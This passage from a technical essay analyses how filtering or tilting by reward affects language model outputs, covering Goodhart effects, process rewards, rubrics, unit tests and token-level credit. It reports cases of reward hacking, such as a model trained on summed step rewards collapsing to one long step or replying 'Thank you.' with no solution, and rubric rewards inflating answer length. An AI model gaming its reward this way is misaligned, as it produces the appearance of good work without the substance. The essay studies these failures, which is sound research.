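More recent measurements also point to light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined reward distributions for several prompts and models. The main body was often skewed, but the upper tail closely matched a truncated normal distribution. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail parameter for each prompt, but its rewards have a maximum of 1, and "heavy" means that many responses score close to that maximum. No term can be huge, so these heavy tails are not the kind that cause condensation.

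These results may not carry over to other rewards. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* predicts that heavy tails are much more likely when the reward depends on real-world outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent's profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping such a reward would remove the tail, but the agent would then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

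### Light tails with dependent errors

Light tails protect quality only if the error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice it is not. In earlier experiments, strong optimisation against small reward models had lowered quality. Kwa and colleagues measured light tails, so they suggest that dependence between error and quality explains this result.

Suppose quality V and error X are jointly normal, with standard deviations 1 and 2 and correlation −0.6. The covariance of V with the reward U is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the variance of U is 2.6. The expected quality at reward U is −0.077U, so selecting for higher rewards steadily lowers expected quality, even though both V and X have light tails.

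Selecting for high reward can also fail when the error averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the quality V is standard normal, and the error X is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high rewards then come almost entirely from outputs with V in that interval. They state that the expected quality tends to 0 as the reward threshold rises, but the limit is 1, because among these outputs, those with V near 1 need the least error to pass. Their conclusion still holds, since expected quality levels off as the threshold rises.

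El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that dependence can reverse the role of the tail. In its example, the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the quality, and expected quality falls to zero faster when the tail is lighter.

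*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct responses had higher average rewards, but the rewards of incorrect ones often had a larger variance, so the highest-reward responses can be incorrect. To illustrate, suppose half of all responses are correct and rewards are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct responses and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. Then 63% of responses with a reward of at least 2 are correct, compared with 26% of those with at least 4 and less than 1% of those with at least 6.

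## Rewards that are built as sums

Many rewards are defined as sums. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* gives the examples of attribute control and repetition penalties, which add up over neighbouring tokens. Other rewards add up over reasoning steps, checklist items, unit tests or separate tasks. Conditioning on such a sum passing a threshold does not always tilt the distributions of its parts, because many terms can vary together in only one or two ways.

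### Log-likelihood ratios

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. The trained policy π then defines a reward of its own, which *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as a sum over tokens:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/P(y)) = sum over i of β log(π(yᵢ | earlier tokens)/P(yᵢ | earlier tokens)).

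The split is exact because both models generate one token at a time. An answer of 500 tokens has 500 parts.

The tilt of P by this reward is proportional to P(y)^(1−λβ) π(y)^(λβ). At λ = 1/β the tilt is π, whose expected reward is β D(π||P). So if the limit theorem applies, filtering P's outputs for a log ratio of at least D(π||P) gives tokens distributed as in the trained model. This is an impractical way to sample from π, because if D(π||P) is 20 nats, fewer than one output in 480 million passes. More outputs pass if the log ratio only has to be at least zero, meaning that π is at least as likely as P to produce the output. For the same divergence, if the log ratio is normally distributed, about one output in 1,300 passes, and the limiting tilt is proportional to the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities.

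The terms are less dependent than the tokens. If we subtract from each term its expected value given the earlier tokens, the remainders are uncorrelated, because each has mean zero given those tokens. The expected values can still vary together, and a few tokens can dominate the sum. Suppose P refuses a request half the time, π refuses it 90% of the time, and the two models are otherwise identical. The token that decides whether to refuse contributes the entire log ratio, which is log 1.8 for a refusal and log 0.2 for an answer. Any threshold between those values keeps only refusals, although π still answers 10% of the time.

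The tokens that matter most can also change during training. In an experiment in *Se-DPO* (2026), which learns a weight for each token, an early checkpoint and the final one agreed on only 33.6% of the top fifth of tokens, compared with 20% expected by chance. How concentrated the sum is should therefore be measured on the checkpoint that supplies the reward.

### Scores for reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, often between 0 and 1. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows a training example with nine steps, three of planning and six of solving. Nine would be enough if the steps were independent and equally variable. By the formula for blocks, the distribution of each step's score given the exact sum would then be about 0.003 nats from its tilt.

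How the scores are combined matters more. *TrajSelector* (2025) averages them, and *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses their geometric mean. Taking logarithms turns a product or a geometric mean into a sum, so the theorem covers both when the number of steps is fixed, but it does not cover the minimum score.

To compare the rules, suppose that step scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The table uses thresholds that make the average score of a kept step 0.9 under each rule. The results for the two means are limits as the number of steps grows, while the result for the minimum is exact for any number of steps.

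| Threshold | Density of a kept step's score x | Share below 0.8 | Share below 0.5 | Relative entropy per step (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at least 0.9 | proportional to exp(10x) | 13.5% | 0.7% | 1.30 |
| Geometric mean at least 0.895 | proportional to x⁸ | 13.4% | 0.2% | 1.31 |
| Minimum at least 0.8 | constant above 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |

The minimum reaches 0.8 exactly when every step does, so the filter truncates each step's distribution at 0.8, and no other step can make up for a low score. With ten steps, about one solution in ten million passes. The filter requires the share of steps scoring at least 0.8 to equal 1, its highest possible value, and the theorem excludes this boundary case. If steps depend on previous ones, the filter works like the earlier example that forbade two tails in a row. It removes every low-scoring step and reweights the remaining ones by the chance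 that the rest of the solution passes.

With the geometric mean, higher scores on other steps can make up for a low score, but a very low score is hard to offset. Raising a step's score from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.105 to the sum of logs, so it takes 66 such improvements to offset one step with a score of 0.001.

Even when the reward is the minimum score, RL with a KL penalty differs from a filter because it still allows solutions with a bad step. Its optimum reweights P by exp(λ × minimum), so solutions with the same worst score keep the relative probabilities they had under P. If the steps are independent, then given the worst score, every other score follows its original distribution restricted to values at or above it.

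The steps in a real solution are far from independent. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that later steps inherit an earlier error, so they label each step by whether the solution is correct up to that point. These labels can change only once, from correct to wrong. Their sum is the number of steps before the first error, so requiring a sum of at least seven out of ten means that the first seven steps must be correct. The threshold truncates the first seven labels and puts no condition on the other three.

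Other process reward models score a step by generating continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. For these models, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the last score selects better solutions than the product or the minimum, because the estimates for different steps depend on one another. The last score can also be written as the sum of the initial estimate and the change at each step. If the estimates were exact, these changes would be uncorrelated. But their variances would add up to only p(1 − p), where p is the success rate under P, because the final value is either 0 or 1. Adding steps would split this total into smaller parts without increasing it, and a threshold on the last score would still keep only the correct solutions.

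When researchers use step scores to choose among finished solutions, the rule for combining the scores often makes little difference. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the mean does slightly better than the minimum and that the maximum does poorly. In *Grounding the Score*, the geometric mean is the best or nearly the best of five rules.

Cheng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model, crediting each reasoning step with either the sum of the rewards from that step on or their minimum. With the sum, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, below the model's 39.5 before training. With the minimum, it reached 49.3, and 53.3 when a tenth of the problems also had known answers. Training with the sum had made planning steps, which scored well, more likely and attempts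 to solve the problem less likely.

This evidence is about dividing credit under an imperfect reward model, so a filter on finished solutions might not fail in the same way. Training on process rewards alone still broke down at step 270, even with the minimum.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a checklist of criteria for answers to one prompt. A second language model, the judge, usually decides which criteria an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares a weighted sum of separate verdicts with a single overall score that has no separate parts, which a judge gives after reading the whole checklist.

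Recent rubrics are fairly long. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts with 16 criteria to test rankings and prompts with 31 or 32 for training. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), the number of requests to the judge implies about 30 criteria per answer on medical prompts and 27 on science prompts.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that with a weighted sum, an answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the points by meeting easier ones. The paper treats this compensation as a flaw, but it also makes a tilt possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) removes it for essential criteria by setting the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one of them or only partly meets two. Any positive reward threshold then excludes every such answer, while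 the other criteria can still compensate for one another.

The larger difficulty is that every criterion measures the same answer. Suppose each criterion's score has variance 1 and is the sum of a shared quality and an independent normal error. A filter keeps the top tenth of answers by total score. Tilting by the total score would leave the variance of every criterion's score at 1.

| Correlation between criteria | Number of criteria | Variance of one criterion's score | Variance of the shared quality |
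|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.92 | none shared |
| 0 | 100 | 0.99 | none shared |
| 0.09 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.09 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

When the criteria are independent, a longer checklist brings the distribution of each score closer to its tilt. At a correlation of 0.6, the variance of one score stays near 0.5 however many criteria there are. The correlated criteria all measure one shared quality, and adding more of them doesn't split it into parts. The quality's distribution moves away from the tilt because a longer checklist measures the quality more accurately. In the limit, the total determines the quality exactly, and the filter truncates its distribution.

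The figure of 0.6 comes from *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), where experts scored 210 reports on five criteria. The pairwise correlations between criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged 0.60. But the reports came from three agents and 70 prompts, so part of the correlation reflects easy prompts and strong agents. A filter on one policy's answers to one prompt depends only on how the criteria correlate across those answers.

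Yazdani and colleagues measured that correlation with 48 answers per prompt and found it to be much lower. Among criteria whose verdicts varied, it averaged between 0.04 and 0.12 on four datasets. A single quality factor explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs, which supports the model behind the table. However, between 52% and 80% of the criteria received the same verdict on every answer in a group. These criteria add a constant to the total, so a filter can select only on the smaller number that vary.

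A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many criteria remain. The average of n equally variable scores with common correlation ρ varies as much as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), a measure called effective rank reduces to the same number when all correlations are equal. Ten criteria with a correlation of 0.6 count as 1.6, and no number of them would count as more than 1.7. On the science prompts, about eight of the 27 criteria varied for Qwen3.5-4B. With the dataset's average correlation of 0.09, they count as about five. That is enough for a rough tilt of single verdicts, but not for a close one.

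Unequal criteria lower the number further. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score when an answer meets it minus the average score when it does not. For one judge, the gains averaged 22 log-odds units, with a standard deviation of 9.3. If answers meet two criteria equally often and we ignore the judge's errors, a criterion with a gain one standard deviation above average contributes about six times as much variance as one with a gain one standard deviation below.

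Equalising the gains lowered the share of answer groups in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%, because it magnified the errors on criteria with small gains. Clipping extreme scores raised the share to 77.2%. Within a group, the clipped reward is still a sum over criteria, but no single criterion can dominate it.

Repeating a requirement has a similar effect. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes rubrics in which several criteria express one requirement, and groups those criteria together. Suppose three of ten equally weighted criteria always agree and the rest are independent. These three then act as a single part with triple weight. That part supplies 9/16 of the reward's variance, so the reward's effective number of parts is below two.

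### Unit tests

A coding problem can have many tests, but they all run on one program. If the program misreads its input, most of the tests fail together. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses the formula above to count correlated tests. With this formula, 100 tests with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 3.3 independent tests.

The usual reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so filtering on it is a truncation. The fraction of tests passed is a sum, and the mix of tests determines which failures a threshold below 100% allows. *Beyond Binary* (2026) notes that tests differ in difficulty, but the pass rate weights them equally. If 18 of 20 tests check easy inputs, a program that mishandles every hard input can still pass 90%.

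This may help explain why the pass rate is a weaker training signal than it looks. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that rewarding the pass rate gives feedback more often than the all-or-nothing reward but does not reliably produce better models. The pass-rate updates did not consistently raise the probability of programs that pass every test.

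Some partial scores are not sums over tests. One reward in *RefineRL* (2026) is the fraction of tests that a program passes before its first failure. With 20 tests, a program meets a threshold of 0.7 if it passes the first 14, whatever its results on the other six. The same is true of reasoning steps that inherit an earlier error. The paper's preferred reward squares this fraction. Squaring changes the tilt, but filtering at 0.49 on the square keeps the same programs as filtering at 0.7 on the fraction.

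### Scores over many separate tasks

An agent's benchmark score is an average over tasks, which can be both numerous and independent. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents* uses 70 tasks with about 15 pass-or-fail checks each. It compares this benchmark with APEX-v1, which has 200 tasks with about 29 checks each, and APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks with about four checks each.

The checks within a task grade the same piece of work, so they behave like items in a rubric. On APEX-Agents, the best model passes 53.9% of checks on average. Four independent checks at that rate would all pass 8% of the time, but the best reported rate of passing every check in a task is 24%. Some of the excess arises because tasks differ in difficulty.

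Between tasks the situation is better. Suppose an agent attempts 480 tasks in separate sessions, with a success probability of 4% on half of them and 44% on the rest. Its expected score is 24%, and about one complete run in 2,800 scores at least 30%. If we keep only those runs, the limiting tilt multiplies the odds of success on every task by 1.5, which raises 4% to 5.9% and 44% to 54%. No task contributes more than 0.4% of the variance, so these probabilities accurately describe each task in a kept run.

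If success on a task means passing all its checks, the distribution of successful attempts within the task is still truncated. The threshold on the average changes only how often attempts succeed.

Tasks can fail for the same reason and still be independent, meaning that one task's result does not change the chances of success on the next. In several separate responses, Gemini made the same mistake when calling a library for writing Word documents. A gap in the model's knowledge like this lowers its success probability on every task that needs the library, but the attempts remain independent. In a single long session where the agent carries its memory and files from task to task, however, an early decision can affect everything after it, as the choice of plan did in the previous section. The number of tasks is then a poor guide to how accurate the tilt is.

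### Outputs that choose their length

So far every output has had the same number of parts. But most language models determine the length of their outputs, so the filter also selects for length.

Suppose an output is equally likely to have 10 or 40 parts, and each part succeeds half the time. The table compares a threshold on the total with a threshold on the average.

| Filter | Short outputs that pass | Long outputs that pass | Share of short outputs among those kept | Average length kept |
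|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25 |
| At least 8 successes | 5.5% | 99.998% | 5% | 38.4 |
| At least 70% successes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 95% | 11.4 |

Nearly every long output has at least eight successes, so the threshold on the total mostly selects for length. The long outputs it keeps still succeed on only about half their parts. The threshold on the average favours short outputs because the average of ten parts has twice the standard deviation of the average of 40. A threshold on the minimum also favours short outputs, since each extra part is another chance to fail.

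With no limit on length, favoring a high total can amount almost entirely to favoring long outputs. Suppose the output has a 1% chance of ending after each part, for an average length of 100 parts. Tilting by the total multiplies the weight of an output with n parts by ((1 + exp(λ))/2)ⁿ on average, while the probability of reaching that length falls only like 0.99ⁿ. For λ above 0.02, the weights grow faster than the probabilities shrink, so no tilted distribution exists. A filter that requires at least 1,000 successes still works, but the outputs it keeps have about 1,980 parts when they reach the threshold, and each part succeeds 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, so the filter changes almost nothing except when the output stops.

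DPO's log ratio avoids this problem at λ = 1/β, where the tilt is the trained policy and so produces answers of the same lengths. For other sums, how the reward treats length can strongly affect training. Cheng and colleagues subtracted from each step's reward the average reward per step in other answers to the same problem. Answers with more steps had more subtracted in total, and the model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step. With process rewards alone, it eventually learned to reply with something like "Thank you." and no solution.

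Answers can grow longer even when the reward isn't a sum over the text. A rubric has a fixed number of criteria, but a longer answer has more chances to meet them. Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on the usual weighted sum of criteria, and the median answer length, averaged over four datasets, rose by 134%. When the reward was instead a single quality estimated from the pattern of verdicts, the length rose by 22%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were 18% and 5%.

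One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each length so that similar shares pass. In the example with two lengths, requiring at least 7 successes out of 10 for short outputs and at least 23 out of 40 for long ones passes 17% of the short outputs and 21% of the long ones. Short outputs then make up 44% of those kept, close to their original 50%. The number of parts is fixed within each length, so the theorem applies to each group with its own λ.

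## Learned rewards that return a single score

Most learned reward models read the prompt and the complete output and return one number, without the named parts of a rubric or a set of unit tests. A threshold on that number still truncates the distribution of outputs. The conditional limit theorem could also describe the tokens inside the kept outputs if the score were implicitly a sum of many weakly dependent contributions. Yang and colleagues assume a sum over independent tokens, but call this a simplification that may not fit realistic cases.

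### Every reward is a sum

The best argument for a hidden sum is that every reward has one. Let eᵢ be the expected final reward given the first i tokens, when P generates the rest. Before the first token, e₀ is the expected reward m(P). After the last token, eₙ is the reward r(y) itself. Let cᵢ = eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁ be the change that token i makes. When we add up the changes, the intermediate values cancel, so

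r(y) = m(P) + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

The changes are also uncorrelated. Averaging eᵢ over the possible choices of token i gives eᵢ₋₁, so cᵢ has mean zero given the earlier text. That text already fixes every earlier change cⱼ, so the product cⱼcᵢ has mean zero too. The cross terms in the variance vanish, which leaves

Var(r) = E[c₁²] + E[c₂²] + … + E[cₙ²].

A sequence like e₀, e₁, …, eₙ, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is called a martingale. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) applies this decomposition to a harmfulness score and proves that E[cᵢ²] is the average amount by which token i reduces the remaining variance. Dividing E[cᵢ²] by Var(r) gives the token's share of the variance.

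An output of 1,000 tokens therefore has 1,000 uncorrelated terms that add up exactly to its reward, whatever the reward is. The theorem in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* still does not apply. It requires the reward to be a sum over adjacent states of a Markov chain. The terms seem to meet this condition if a state is the whole text so far, because cᵢ then depends only on two adjacent states. But no such state ever occurs twice, which rules out the theorem, as it does for outputs shorter than a model's context window.

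### A reward fixed by the first token

Suppose the reward depends only on the first token and has a standard normal distribution under P. Then c₁ has all the variance, and every later change is zero. A threshold of 1 truncates the distribution of the first token, and the later tokens follow P given the text before them. The kept outputs are therefore as far from the closest tilt as in the earlier example of a single normal reward (0.678 nats), regardless of their length.

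### A reward that depends on parity

Suppose an output is a list of n numbers, each negative with probability one half, independently of the others. The reward is 1 if their product is positive and 0 if it is negative. Changing the sign of any number changes the reward, so every number matters equally. But the expected reward given the numbers so far stays at one half until the last number, which moves it to 0 or 1. The last number therefore accounts for all the variance in the reward, and which number that is depends on the order.

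If a filter keeps only positive products, any n − 1 of the signs still look like fair coin flips, and the same is true under every tilt. Neither method changes how often negative numbers appear, so their frequency is the same in filtered and tilted outputs. The outputs still differ because the filter removes every negative product, while any finite tilt leaves some.

Suppose instead that there are 1,000 numbers and each is negative with probability 0.001. The variance is now well spread, with no position accounting for more than 0.41% of it. The variance-share formula for independent parts would give an effective number of parts of at least 246 at every position. But the reward still takes only two values, and the filter truncates it.

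The shares are misleading here because they average each position over outputs, which hides a decisive token when its position varies between outputs. A typical output has one or two negative numbers, or none, at unpredictable positions. In the second half of the list, a single negative number changes the expected reward by between 0.37 and 1.

### Uncorrelated changes can depend on each other

The size of a change can also depend on all the earlier text. Suppose the first token selects a plain or an experimental style with equal probability. Each of the next 100 tokens then adds a normally distributed amount to the reward, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 in the plain style or 2 in the experimental style. The expected reward is zero in both styles, so the first token has no share of the variance.

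A filter that requires a reward of at least 50 keeps about one in 160 experimental outputs and about three in ten million plain ones. The first token therefore selects the experimental style in 99.995% of kept outputs, compared with 93% of outputs under the tilt with a mean reward of 50. The style affects every later token, like the shared plans in an earlier section, even though all the changes are uncorrelated.

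The exact formulas for the next token explain why the expected reward is not enough. The tilt multiplies the probability of token i by

E[exp(λr) given the first i tokens] / E[exp(λr) given the first i − 1 tokens].

The filter multiplies the token's probability by the corresponding ratio of probabilities of passing. This ratio and the tilt's ratio both depend on the whole distribution of the final reward, while cᵢ measures only the change in its mean. The mean is enough when λ is small, because the tilt then multiplies the token's probability by about 1 + λcᵢ.

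Language models make early choices that affect the size of later changes. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find digit strings that produce a given output from a known function. The model sometimes derived the digits from the function's structure and sometimes guessed whole strings. Deriving one digit of a four-digit string cuts the 10,000 possibilities to 1,000, while ruling out one guess leaves 9,999. The model derived the digits 85% of the time on problems like those in training, but less than half the time on three harder sets.

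### What the first half of an output reveals

The squared correlation between eᵢ and the final reward equals the share of variance that the first i tokens hold. If all the outputs are samples from P for one prompt, the squared correlation for any other score computed from those tokens is a lower bound on that share, because no such score correlates more strongly with the final reward than eᵢ does.

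Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, found that a reward model's scores for partial responses correlated strongly with its scores for the full ones. They used llama-7b and HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between replies, and ended each partial response where the language model was uncertain about the next token, which tends to be the end of a phrase or idea. If such a correlation is computed across many prompts, though, it also reflects which prompts are easy.

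They also found that longer partial responses scored higher on average. The expected final reward cannot rise on average as text is added, so an ordinary reward model's scores for partial responses are not the values eᵢ.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models to estimate eᵢ. Standard training uses only the score at the last token. Nikulkov added penalties that push the score at each earlier token towards the next score and the final one, trained the models on preference pairs, and tested how often they picked the preferred response when given only the first half of each. Seven standard reward models picked correctly 48% to 60% of the time, close to chance. With the added penalties, the largest model, based on Qwen3 32B, picked correctly 88.9% of the time from half of each response and 93.6% from the full responses.

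So the first half of a response can contain most of the information that separates it from another response. But half a response has hundreds of tokens, and this accuracy could come from one decisive token or from small contributions by all of them. The pairs also come from a dataset rather than from one reference policy. In one of Nikulkov's examples, a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers has 10 where 8 should be, and the score drops sharply at that single token, then partly recovers.

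Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, shortened the responses in the training data instead. They trained reward models from gemma-2b-it and tested them on the benchmark RewardBench. On one preference dataset, accuracy was 75.9% after training on either full responses or the first half of each, 76.4% after training on the first 40%, and 69.9% after training on the first quarter. Although overall accuracy was the same with full and half responses, using half responses lowered accuracy on chat from 80.7% to 73.2% and raised it on reasoning from 70.4% to 77.7%.

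The result also held for responses written by people, with 70.1% accuracy for full responses and 70.6% for halves, so it is not just a side effect of how language models generate text. A reward model therefore learns little extra from the second half of the responses. A model trained this way could still give very different scores to responses that differ only in the second half.

### Where tuning changes the next token

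Other researchers have compared tuned models with their reference models at each position. The relative entropy of a whole output is the sum, over positions, of the average relative entropy between their next-token distributions. For the exact tilt with small λ, position i contributes about ½λ²E[cᵢ²], so each position's share of the divergence is roughly its share of the reward's variance. Young proves an upper bound of the same form for a trained model, under assumptions about how its parameters affect each position.

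The divergence is therefore indirect evidence about the reward. It is reliable only if training ended near the tilted distribution and the tilt is weak.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety-tuned models diverge from their untuned versions largely in the first few output tokens. Young's explanation is that these tokens often determine whether the response is harmful, for example by starting a refusal. If the score depends only on the first k tokens, the tilt does not change any later next-token distribution.

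Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern outside safety. They compared a Llama 3 model trained with DPO to its reference model on 1,000 instructions, and the divergence started high and fell over the course of the response. They also took the first tokens from the tuned model and the rest from the reference model. For the same total divergence, responses built this way earned higher rewards than those made by blending the two models at every token, which suggests that early changes raise the reward more per nat.

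The early tokens may also change more because the model has more plausible options for them. On prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) found much higher uncertainty at the first tokens than at later ones, where more context narrows the options.

Where the divergence occurs also depends on the method of optimisation. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) optimises each response while generating it, and reports a divergence of around 5 at most positions and close to 8 at some later ones. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety before answering, and reports high divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and very little on general prompts. We therefore cannot tell how the reward is spread from the location of the divergence alone.

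### The minority of tokens that drive RL gains

For reasoning models, the changes are sparse rather than mainly early. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RL on verifiable problems. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each problem in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and compared each trained model's next-token distributions with the original's on the same text. The distributions were almost the same at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the one called SimpleRL.

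On average, the divergence was highest near the start and rose slightly again at the end. In individual responses, however, large differences appeared sporadically throughout, like the rare negative numbers in the parity example.

The same team then swapped tokens between the models where their distributions differed most. The table gives the number of tokens that actually changed per response.

| Text mainly from | Tokens taken from | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
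|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Original | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Original | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Original | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gains come from many decisions rather than one. This is the best evidence here that there are more than a handful of parts. But one early swap can change all the text that follows, so the effects of 38 swaps need not be independent.

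In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) selected tokens by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. In over a million tokens written by Qwen3-8B, about half had entropy below 0.01 and a fifth had entropy above 0.672. High-entropy tokens were often words such as "however" or "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction.

They then trained models with DAPO but updated them only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-32B averaged 70.7 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 66.6 when they trained it on all tokens. The gain was smaller for the 14-billion-parameter model (64.4 against 61.4) and almost nothing for the 8-billion one (54.2 against 53.7). Models trained only on the other four-fifths did much worse. The method also improved Llama-3.1-8B's results over training on all tokens, but the model scored so low with either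 method that Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing.

A fifth of a 7,000-token response is 1,400 tokens, which would be plenty for the principle to apply if their contributions were independent and similar in size. But entropy does not measure those contributions. For example, the choice between two synonyms can have high entropy and no effect on the answer.

Low entropy limits a token's effect. For a 0/1 reward, E[cᵢ²] is at most half the token's average entropy, so a token with entropy 0.01 contributes at most 0.005, while the reward's total variance can be as high as 0.25. But a long response has thousands of such tokens, and the bound still allows them to account for a large share of the variance together. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to better exploration during training, since updating on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy kept the model's choices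 more varied.

### Methods that divide a score among tokens

Some training methods turn a single score into a reward for each token. In the usual setup, as *RED* (2024) describes it, the last token receives the whole score and every other token receives zero. *RED* redistributes the score over the tokens. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) divides it in proportion to the attention weight that the reward model's last layer gives each token. *SCAR* (2025) objects that attention weights are never negative, so they cannot easily penalize a bad phrase in a good response.

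*SCAR* divides the score among tokens or phrases using Shapley values from game theory, which measure how much each one changes the score on average when the pieces of text are added in random order. On three language tasks, *SCAR* learned faster and reached higher rewards than training with the undivided score or with attention weights.

Any such division gives numbers that add up for one finished output, but this does not make the reward additive across outputs. In the parity example, suppose the empty list counts as positive. Each negative number then has a Shapley value of 0 if the list has two of them, and −1/3 if it has three. The credit for a negative number depends on how many others there are anywhere in the list, while an additive reward would give it the same credit every time.

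If the token rewards add up to the original score for every output, the tilt and truncation stay the same, so dividing the score among tokens can at most help training approach its target. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that the division makes training less noisy when each token affects rewards only within a short window. But the division was supposed to show whether a learned score has this short-range structure.

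### How far dependence reaches in text

If distant parts of a text were nearly independent, a score that added up local features would behave like a sum of independent blocks. A common measure of dependence is mutual information, which is how much knowing one symbol reduces uncertainty about another a given distance away. In a finite-state Markov chain with short memory, mutual information falls exponentially with distance.

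*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found a much slower decline in C4, a large collection of web text. The mutual information between characters fell roughly as distance to the power −0.12 over at least a hundredfold range of distances, so a 100-fold increase in distance reduced it by only about 42%. The mutual information was smaller in Wikipedia, with signs of a sharper decline at long range.

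Long-range dependence in text is difficult to measure. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) found that mutual information fell exponentially in two datasets and levelled off after about ten characters. The paper expressed doubt that this method could detect the long-range dependence that other methods had found.

Text written by a model may differ from human text. *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (2023) cites a similar difference in music, where correlations fell as a power law in natural pieces and exponentially in generated ones. For language models, the difference also depends on the sampling temperature. According to *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026), text can be repetitive at low temperatures and incoherent at high ones, while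 intermediate temperatures mostly reproduce the statistics of natural text, including its long-range structure.

Suppose a reward adds up local contributions whose dependence falls with distance as slowly as that between characters in C4. For weak dependence, mutual information is about half the squared correlation, so the correlation would fall like the distance to the power −0.06. If all the correlations were positive, the variance of the sum over n tokens would grow almost like n². Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would then raise the effective number of parts by only about a third. Real contributions could be much less correlated, because characters can share a topic or format that doesn't affect the reward.

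### A test for hidden parts

None of the experiments above measured a reward's variance shares for one policy and one prompt. A researcher could measure them and also test the theorem's predictions directly. The outputs should have fixed lengths, say 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens, so that the filter cannot select for length. The test needs perhaps 100,000 scored samples from P at each length.

The scores alone give the distance between the filtered outputs and a tilt. The earlier formula for independent parts holds for any reward in this form:

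D(T||Q) = −log P(r ≥ t) + log Z − λ × (average reward of the kept outputs).

Here log Z is the log moment generating function, the logarithm of the average of exp(λr) under P. Adding more tokens helps only if this distance grows more slowly than the length. One can check this by plotting two quantities against length: log Z at a fixed λ, and −log P(r ≥ t) with t proportional to the length. The table shows the results for three artificial rewards, with λ = 1 and t rising from 1 to 8. All three are normal with mean 0 and have standard deviation 1 at 100 tokens.

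| Reward | Quantity | 100 tokens | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over independent tokens | log Z | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| | −log P(r ≥ t) | 1.84 | 2.54 | 3.78 | 6.06 |
| Sum over tokens that all share one cause | log Z | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| | −log P(r ≥ t) | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| First token only | log Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | −log P(r ≥ t) | 1.84 | 3.78 | 10.4 | 35.0 |

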